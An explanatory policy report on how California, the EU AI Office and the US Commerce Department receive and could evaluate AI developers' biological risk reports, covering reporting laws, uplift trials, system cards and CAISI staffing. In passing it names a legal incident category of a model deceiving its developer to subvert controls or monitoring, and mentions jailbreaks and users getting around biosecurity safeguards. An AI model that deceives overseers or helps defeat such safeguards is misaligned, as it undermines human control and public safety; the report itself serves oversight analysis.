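# Whether government agencies can evaluate and act on AI biological risk reports

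## What AI biological risk reports are and who receives them

An AI biological risk report is a filing in which an AI developer tells a government what its model could contribute to making or releasing a biological weapon, which safeguards the developer has placed on the model, or what has gone wrong in its use. The companies that file these reports train the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. They test the models for uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. Risk reports usually cover biological weapons alongside chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (together called CBRN), cyberattacks and loss of control over the model itself.

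Three public bodies are the main recipients. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports under a 2025 state law, and the European Commission's AI Office receives them under the EU's AI Act. The U.S. Commerce Department learns about models through voluntary agreements with its testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), which is part of the federal standards agency NIST. None of the three is a health agency or a biodefense agency (one whose job is to prevent, detect or respond to biological attacks).

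Suppose a developer concludes from testing that a person with no laboratory training could get much further towards making a dangerous pathogen with its new model than without it. Who receives the report depends on where the company sells the model, which voluntary documents it has signed, and whether anyone has been harmed. The European Union's AI Office would probably receive a long, largely unredacted document by about the release date. California might get the finding only through a page on the company's website or as part of a periodic summary. Testing staff at the US Department of Commerce might already know, because the company had given them the model to test.

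### California: incident reports and internal-use summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, have additional obligations to the state. The Act does not cover a specialised model trained only on genetic sequences with a fraction of that computing power, even if the model would be useful for designing viruses.

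Most of the Act depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

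Legislators then excluded any risk that comes from information the public can already find, "in a substantially similar form", in a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion matters a great deal for biology because much of the scientific literature on pathogens is open. A developer whose model recites a protocol from a journal article can treat that output as outside the definition. It is much less clear whether the exclusion covers advice from a model that combines steps from dozens of papers, identifies the steps that often fail in the lab and corrects a user's mistakes. Each fact may be public even though the advice as a whole exists nowhere else. The Act provides no test for distinguishing the two cases, and the developer is the first to decide whether the exclusion applies.

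A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
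- the model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception case can arise before harm has occurred. The list omits test results that show high biological uplift, the discovery that users can talk the model out of its refusals, and would-be attackers whom the company catches while they are still planning. The legislature's findings at the head of the bill justify incident reporting as a way for government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge in frontier models, but the definitions it adopted mostly cover a dangerous biological capability only after someone has used it.

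A developer has only 24 hours to disclose such an incident once it learns that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the reports under both deadlines as going to Cal OES, but under the codified text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, the 24-hour disclosure goes to "an authority" appropriate to the incident, including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer chooses the authority. On a plain reading, an outbreak under way would start the 24 hours but a plot that has hurt nobody would not, because the event must already be a critical safety incident. A company could still call the FBI about such a plot.

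The incident report can be very short. Cal OES must ask for the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to ask for test data, the organism or information about the user. Companies submit through a portal that Cal OES runs under its cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page lists only two kinds of filing: critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use assessments.

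Those internal-use summaries are the only California filing that can report a capability finding on its own to the state. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates in writing. The duty covers only risk from internal use, for instance by the company's own researchers or by automated agents working inside it, so it excludes findings about what paying customers could do with the model. It also sets no minimum content for the summary. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, exempts both the summaries and developers' incident reports from California's public records law and restricts access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES must review the incident reports,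 but the review clause does not cover the summaries.

In California, the finding about customers appears in a public transparency report, which a large frontier developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact what it needs to for public safety or national security. It must then keep the unredacted information for five years, but has no duty to send it to Cal OES. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. A company could therefore comply with forty pages on virology experiments or with a single paragraph.

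### The European Union: Model Reports and serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets four duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

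Article 55 is brief, and the working details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept adherence to the Code as a way of demonstrating compliance, and it lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the relevant one here. Meta is not on the list and would have to demonstrate compliance another way.

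Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. Of the filings these laws produce, this one is closest to what a biologist would want to read. The Code names CBRN as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and describes it as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which covers uplift to a novice. In the report, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risk acceptable, and state the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must supply all evaluation results relevant to the risk, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the scores with human baselines where these apply. It must also estimate the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited",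 meaning after testers have tried to draw out everything the model can do.

For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. An outside reader with the right training could look at what the model told a tester about growing a virus and form a view of whether the company scored it fairly. Five samples are too few to settle that question, but California's short statement includes nothing comparable.

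The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with the core justification without delay. Companies must provide the text unredacted unless national security laws that apply to them require otherwise. That exception could matter in biology, since a US company might hold test results that American law forbids it to share with the Office. A signatory updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exemptions, and sooner if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds.

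Serious incidents are reported separately. The AI Act, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The draft guidance covers a parallel duty for "high-risk" AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it does not help providers judge how indirect a chatbot's contribution to a poisoning or an outbreak can be and still count.

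Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the Commission's form for these reports to 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code and cover when the incident began and ended, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the company's response. The company also states any action it recommends that the AI Office take. It can add a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring later. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to hold back.

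Deadlines for the initial report depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. They therefore have twice as long to report a lethal biological attack as a cybersecurity breach. These periods begin when the company learns, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved. With a pathogen, that could be long after the first patients fall ill, because investigators would have to identify the attacker and then find the attacker's chat history. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

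### Commerce: testing agreements and an unfinished rule

The United States has no comparable federal statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress updated in November 2026, Congress has enacted no legislation establishing broad regulatory authority over AI, in biology or in general. The Commerce Department instead has a set of agreements.

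CAISI's newest announced agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says they cover pre-deployment evaluations and other research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that testing can continue after release and that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Such versions are useful for biological evaluations because, when a model refuses every question about pathogens, evaluators learn little about what it would answer if someone bypassed its safeguards. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's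 directives.

These agreements work differently from a reporting law. CAISI receives the model, and its staff produce the findings. No statute sets a trigger or a deadline, and companies can legally decline to take part.

Commerce came close to requiring AI companies to report to it. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The rule would have required any US company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months, to notify the Bureau every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). Companies operating very large computing clusters would have had to report too. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 to correct an incomplete filing and seven to clarify.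 The Bureau thought that at most 15 companies crossed the thresholds. It also planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold a thousand times lower.

The answers would have covered the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The Bureau specifically mentioned tests of whether a model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. It had already collected such information once, through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. Because the Defense Production Act concerns the industrial base, the Bureau's stated purpose was narrower than protecting the public. It wanted the results partly to decide whether that base needed investment to counter the dangers.

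The proposal rested on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The draft's formal status is unclear, as there is no sign of a final rule or a withdrawal notice. A proposed rule is not binding, and the Congressional Research Service's November 2026 survey of federal biosecurity measures lists no requirement for AI developers to report biological test results to Commerce.

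### Capability, safeguards and misuse

The legal categories are based on harm, deadlines and company size. Someone who has to act on risk reports needs to sort them by subject instead, because the subject determines who should read each report and how soon.

A capability assessment, which the developer in the opening example would file, describes what a model can do. It consists of experiments and arguments based on them. Judging it takes people who understand both how to test a language model and how laboratory work with pathogens succeeds or fails, and they usually have weeks to do it.

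Other reports concern safeguard failures, which let users reach abilities the model may already have been known to have. The Congressional Research Service describes an OpenAI competition offering up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards across the board. A report of such a method should go to a security engineer who can reproduce it, confirm the repair and test whether it also works on other companies' models. An agency that hears from several developers is well placed to look into whether other models are affected, but it has days rather than weeks to do so because these methods spread.

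A report of suspected misuse concerns a particular person and may contain account records, conversations and a location. Handling it requires an investigator with legal powers to work with a biologist who can tell a thesis project from preparation for an attack, and a delay of even hours can matter. The facts are also likely to be ambiguous. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that individuals had got around its models' biosecurity safeguards, including blocks on access from certain regions. Anthropic described these individuals as working scientists and did not claim that they meant any harm.

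One episode can involve all of this, as when a user breaks a safeguard and then gets better help than the developer's tests had predicted. Staff doing triage, the first sorting of reports by urgency and by who should read them, would have to split such a report and send the parts to different people.

The mandatory channels work best for capability assessments, particularly through the Model Report, and worst for suspected misuse. On the facts the Congressional Research Service gives, the Anthropic case would be neither a critical safety incident in California nor a serious incident in the EU, because no harm followed. Under the EU Code, a "near miss", meaning an event that could have become a serious incident but did not, can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report. But the company only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days to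 share it, which is sensible for revising a risk estimate but far too slow for finding a suspect. A developer worried about a particular user therefore has to decide for itself whom to contact.

| Channel | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report, to Cal OES | One of four listed events, nearly all involving actual harm | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, internal use or not | 15 days; 24 hours to "an authority" if death or serious injury is imminent | Binding; civil penalties through the Attorney General |
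| California internal-use summary, to Cal OES | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use | Summary, no set standard | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Binding; same enforcement |
| EU Model Report, to the AI Office | Release of a model with systemic risk; material changes | Risk justification, test results, samples, safeguards | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; updates within five business days of approval | Voluntary Code, accepted as showing compliance with binding duties |
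| EU serious-incident report, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or other listed harm to which a model directly or indirectly led | Harm, chain of events, model's role, response; root cause later | Two to 15 days under the Code; "without undue delay" under the Act | Binding duty; the Code supplies the detail |
| Commerce testing agreement, with CAISI | A developer's decision to take part | Access to the model, at times with safeguards removed | None in statute | Voluntary |
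| Commerce quarterly reporting (2024 proposal) | Training above 10^26 operations, or a large computing cluster | Security measures and red-team results, biology included | Quarterly notice; answers within 30 days | None; no sign of a final rule |

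## What it takes to judge a biological risk report

In a capability assessment, a developer uses test results to support a conclusion about how dangerous a model is. The official who receives it has to decide whether the results support that conclusion, which depends on how the developer obtained them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published alongside its model Claude Opus 5, lists the usual sources of evidence: automated evaluations, red-teaming by outside experts, third-party assessments, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. The agency wants to know whether the model could enable someone to make a biological weapon they could not have made without it. Automated tests cost the least but provide the most indirect evidence on that question.

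### Benchmarks

Most automated evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can run on one model after another. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research group SecureBio. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks in their safety documents. An official who reads reports from several companies would therefore see some of the same tests in them, which helps with comparing models.

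A model's scores on biology tests are of limited use for estimating danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many of the questions, in technical language, and that the tests cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen. A novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to do the work by hand. A high score can therefore overstate how much the model would help a novice. Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation builds these tests, call it an "open question" how scores translate into real-world risk.

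Low scores can mislead too, because a model may do badly when testers give it too little computing time or poor instructions, or when its safeguards make it refuse. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the European Commission's science service, Vanschoren (2025) warns that a model with unremarkable general scores may still be dangerous in a specific way. He adds that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms, and that many safety benchmarks include questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He thinks biologists should help develop and run the tests for CBRN risks.

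SecureBio keeps several of its newer benchmarks private, including one on human pathogens. This is reasonable, because published questions can end up in a model's training data, after which a high score may only reflect memory, and some questions are hazardous in themselves. But it means an outsider sees only a percentage and has to trust whoever chose the questions.

Newer tests give the model software tools and a longer job to finish. In one of them, SecureBio found that AI agents could use protein-design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step design task. A developer could make this result sound alarming or reassuring by reporting only half of it.

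### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, follow up on its answers and judge whether its advice would bring someone closer to a weapon. They can recognise when a fluent answer contains an error that would ruin the project, which a multiple-choice score would not reveal. Vanschoren calls red-teaming with human experts indispensable. The most serious question is whether a model can stand in for a world-class weapons scientist, and it is hard to see how to answer it without the opinion of people who know what such scientists do.

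Few people have that expertise, so panels tend to be small. On a panel of eight, one specialist who changes her mind moves the result by 12.5 percentage points. The experts' knowledge also distorts the result, and can do so in either direction. They ask sharper questions than a novice would, so they get more out of the model, but they may also dismiss as elementary an answer that a novice would have needed weeks to find. A reader should look for the number of experts, their fields, how long they had, and whether they scored the same conversations independently and agreed.

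Reviewers also need to know which version of the model was tested. Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that, unless it specifies otherwise, its results come from the final version of the model with safeguards in place. These results measure what an ordinary user can get from the model, but measuring its capabilities requires tests on a version without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only".

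### A controlled trial and its numbers

An uplift trial comes closest to answering the agency's question. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public one so far, with 153 participants, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

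All the participants were novices, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory methods. But most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they knew more than the general public. They worked through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks, before the trial began.

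Four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759), so a developer could accurately report that the trial found "no significant uplift". Nine successes in total are far too few to establish that AI did not help, but an official might well read the developer's summary that way.

One way to see the problem is to ask how large an effect the trial could have detected. By convention, a trial can reliably detect an effect if it would find it four times out of five, while raising a false alarm no more than one time in twenty. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

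n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of people in each group, p₁ the success rate without AI and p₂ the success rate with it. With p₁ at 6.6% and p₂ at 22%, this becomes 7.85 × (0.062 + 0.172) ÷ 0.154², or about 77 people. So success would have had to rise from 6.6% to roughly 22%, more than threefold, before a trial of this size could be relied on to notice. That is 17 people out of 77 instead of four. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and on that basis the threshold is slightly lower, at about 20%.

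By their own calculations, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the chance of detecting the effect would have been about 75%.

The test was weaker than the researchers had planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and at those rates, 75 people in each group would have been enough. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. By the formula above, detecting a true doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

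The confidence interval gives the same information, and an official should look for it first. For the trial's main result, Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it at 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of 1,000 novices would succeed without AI, between about 16 and about 172 might succeed with it. A finding of "no significant uplift" is compatible with everything in that range, including outcomes that a government would treat very differently.

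The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered measure. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in a chain would also be a mistake, because the same model gives only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks.

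The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. A campaigner could cite that last result alone as proof of uplift, but this would be as misleading as the reassuring summary, because the result comes from one of several tasks and leaves out people who stopped attending.

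The trial suggests that a modest benefit is likely and a very large one unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, more than a year before the current generation. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to obtain materials and set everything up. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. A developer that cited the trial in support of a model released today would be relying on evidence about much weaker systems, and the official reading the report would have to check the dates to notice this.

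Recipients need to read developers' own wording with similar care. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic says the model gives "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and immediately adds that it is uncertain about this. A recipient would need to ask whether "limited" means 1.1 times or 2.5 times.

### What an outsider cannot check in a system card

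California keeps the filings it receives confidential, so system cards are the closest substitute that outsiders can examine. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. The company measures chemical and biological risk against two thresholds from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for catastrophic risks, and defines both in the Opus 5 card. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon.

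Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to the card's executive summary, the model differs only modestly from the company's Claude Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for two other models.

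When Anthropic says it "treats" a model as passing the CB-1 threshold, it is describing a precaution rather than a measurement. The Opus 5 card says that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that Anthropic applies the protections anyway. This policy is cautious, but once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, Anthropic considers the exact answer less consequential and may discuss it in less detail. Readers can then get less evidence about a danger after the company has begun to assume it is real.

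An outside reader with only the published card could not check the following:

- Whether the testers scored the model's answers correctly. That takes the full conversations and the scoring rules.
- Whether they drew out everything the model can do. That takes access to a version without safeguards, and time to experiment with it.
- Whether Mythos 5.1 is a sound yardstick. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company says it holds the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", and an error there would carry over to Opus 5.5.
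- Whether the remaining weaknesses would stop a real team. The executive summary does not name them, and a reader who knew them would still have to know what actual weapons programmes lack.
- Whether the safeguards hold. With CB-1 treated as reached, much of the case for releasing the model rests on them, and testing them means trying to break them.

Even a longer public report would have to leave out the most informative conversations from a biological red-teaming exercise, because publishing them would give them to the people the company is worried about. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports covering all its models, and the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted. A government with access to the unredacted material could see what journalists and academics outside the company cannot, which is the best argument for having agencies that receive these reports.

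Judging a new model by comparing it with an older one has raised questions before. Opus 5, released in July, performed about as well as the older Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still placed it below Mythos 5, citing additional evidence. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted judging a model by a similar one that had not crossed the threshold, but asked why the general-access version of Mythos 5 would need stricter biological filters than Opus 5 if the two were so close. Answering that fair question requires the detailed results for both models.

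Thresholds also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' published terms, records that Anthropic reworded CB-2. The older text referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer one, the test is whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but to a lay reader the new wording sounds harder to meet. An official who compares "CB-2 not reached" in an old report and a new one should therefore first check that both refer to the same test.

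Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps, but only for the risks they examined. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the organisations that tested the model before release. METR's published summary (2026) covers whether Opus 5.5 speeds up AI research, so it does not support the biological findings. METR worked through remote access over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR signed off on it. An official who saw "externally tested" in a report would need to ask who did the testing, which risks they examined, and how much freedom they had.

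### Five requirements for a recipient

The trial and the system card suggest what an agency would need in order to judge a capability assessment for itself.

Judging a biological risk report takes biologists who can read the evidence. A virologist can tell whether a task that a model failed is a real obstacle or a detail that a determined person would get around. The virologist or a close colleague also has to be comfortable with statistics, because misreading "no significant uplift" is a statistical mistake. Reviewers also need to know something about how language models work, or they will miss the difference between a model that cannot answer and one that has refused to.

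Reviewers can do little without the underlying data. Nobody could tell from the percentages 5.2 and 6.6 alone that the trial had nine successes in total. The data would include the questions and the model's answers for a benchmark, and the conversations and each expert's scores for red-teaming. An agency might have a legal right to this material, or it might have to ask the developer, who could refuse.

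An agency can settle some doubts only by testing the model again. To do this, it needs access to a version without safeguards, computers secure enough to hold the results, and staff who know how to get a model to perform at its best. The agency could check whether the reported scores are too low without repeating a laboratory trial, either by rerunning a sample of the developer's benchmark with more computing time or by asking the model new questions.

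Classified knowledge of real threats matters because the thresholds involve claims about people as well as models. CB-2 is based on the assumption that scarce human expertise is the main barrier to developing novel weapons, and CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training. Intelligence services have to establish whether such people are trying to make weapons, what they already have and where they have failed. If the groups that worry a government already have a trained microbiologist but cannot obtain materials, a model that is good at laboratory advice adds less to the danger than one would expect from its scores. It adds more if those groups are struggling with troubleshooting. Biologists without a security clearance could not tell from a Model Report which case applies.

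The last requirement is speed. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. An eight-week laboratory trial that started on 24 July would have ended around 18 September, after the second release and four days before the third. Hong and colleagues took another six months after their trial to publish. An agency that wants to influence a release has weeks at most, so it needs experts, access and test equipment in place before the report arrives.

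These requirements partly conflict, since rerunning tests takes time and requiring security clearances leaves fewer biologists to choose from. An agency could borrow virologists from a health agency and get threat assessments from an intelligence service instead of employing every expert itself, as long as the experts involved can legally see the report and are available when it comes in.

### When passing a report on is enough

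One could argue that all this is too much to expect of a recipient. Emergency call handlers do not practise medicine, and an office that receives risk reports might likewise only need to recognise what a report is about, how urgent it is and whom to call. Expertise in biological weapons is scarce, and spreading it over several such offices could leave each with one overworked specialist. A simple office with a good list of contacts would be cheaper and might well be faster.

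For suspected misuse this is mostly right. Investigators have to make the decisions, and any time the recipient spends on its own analysis delays them. The office needs a phone line that is answered at night and someone on duty who can recognize that a report concerns a person who may be preparing an attack. It does not need to decide whether the suspect's plan would have worked. Reports of harm that has already happened are similar at first, because doctors and health authorities have to hear about an outbreak before anyone works out what part a model played in it. Working that out later takes the same skills as judging a capability assessment.

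An office that receives a report of a safeguard failure, such as a new jailbreak, can send it to security engineers elsewhere without understanding the biology. But if it forwards each company's report separately, it loses the chance to spot a method that works on several companies' models. To spot such methods, it needs some technical staff of its own or a partner that receives all the reports.

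The argument fails for capability assessments, because the reader has to judge the evidence to know whether there is anything to refer. Such a report may not look urgent. Its important finding may be that a trial showed no significant difference, or that a new model differs only modestly from the last one, and a capable generalist would file either report without referring it. The only way around this is to send every capability assessment to specialists automatically. That would be feasible, since Commerce expected at most 15 companies to cross the thresholds in its 2024 proposal. The specialists, rather than the recipient, would then have to meet the five requirements, and the recipient would need legal permission to show them the full text.

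## The Commerce Department's capacity to evaluate biological risk

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, receives models rather than documents, so its staff can check claims that readers of a system card have to take on trust. How much this helps in evaluating biological risk depends on who the staff are, which tests they run and whether anyone acts on the results.

The center began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By 30 September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security"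 but kept biology in the center's remit. The center was to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The same wording appears on the center's home page under its newest name. Biology is less prominent in NIST (2026), a set of slides dated 27 March that lists five focus areas for CAISI: AI adoption at home, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The slides are weak evidence of how staff spend their time, but they do show how many other tasks compete with biology for a small budget.

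### Staff and money

Neither the center's headcount nor the number of biologists on its staff is public. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, describes six small teams. One, Chem/Bio, covers both chemistry and biology. The others work on agent security, applied systems, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. None was hiring.

The center's budget gives a rough idea of its size. Congress provided $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has estimated the cost of the center's work, therefore puts the center's 2026 funding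 at about $15 million. The loan did not extend beyond fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the center about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. Six equal teams would have five to seven people each. Staffing could be higher if other agencies lend employees or guest researchers bring their own funding, and the teams are unlikely to be equal. Still, a Chem/Bio team of more than about ten people would be surprising.

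The center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is much larger. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press reports an eightfold funding gap, probably because it leaves out the loan.

CAISI has tried to recruit biologists. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited applications from biosecurity experts and from computational and structural biologists. The hiring stopped nine months later, and it is unclear whether the center had filled its posts or run out of money. The Associated Press reports that staff have left, without saying how many or from which teams.

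Government pay makes these people hard to attract. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum that most government employees can earn, and senior researchers often receive five times that maximum or more. CAISI also requires US citizenship and generally expects people to work in its Washington or San Francisco offices.

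The kind of biologist matters as well as the number. Computational and structural biologists study molecules largely with software, so they are well placed to judge whether a model can design a protein. Judging whether a model could help a novice grow a virus takes laboratory experience, because much of the difficulty is in the hands-on work. The "biosecurity experts" in the recruitment notice may include people with that experience. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commentary on the administration's 2025 AI strategy, urges agencies to look for people who know both biology and AI, and not to give biosecurity evaluations to generalists.

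### What the center does with a model

CAISI has strong access to models: it can test them before release, and developers frequently reduce or remove safeguards for it. When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That total covers all subjects, and NIST has not said how many evaluations included biology.

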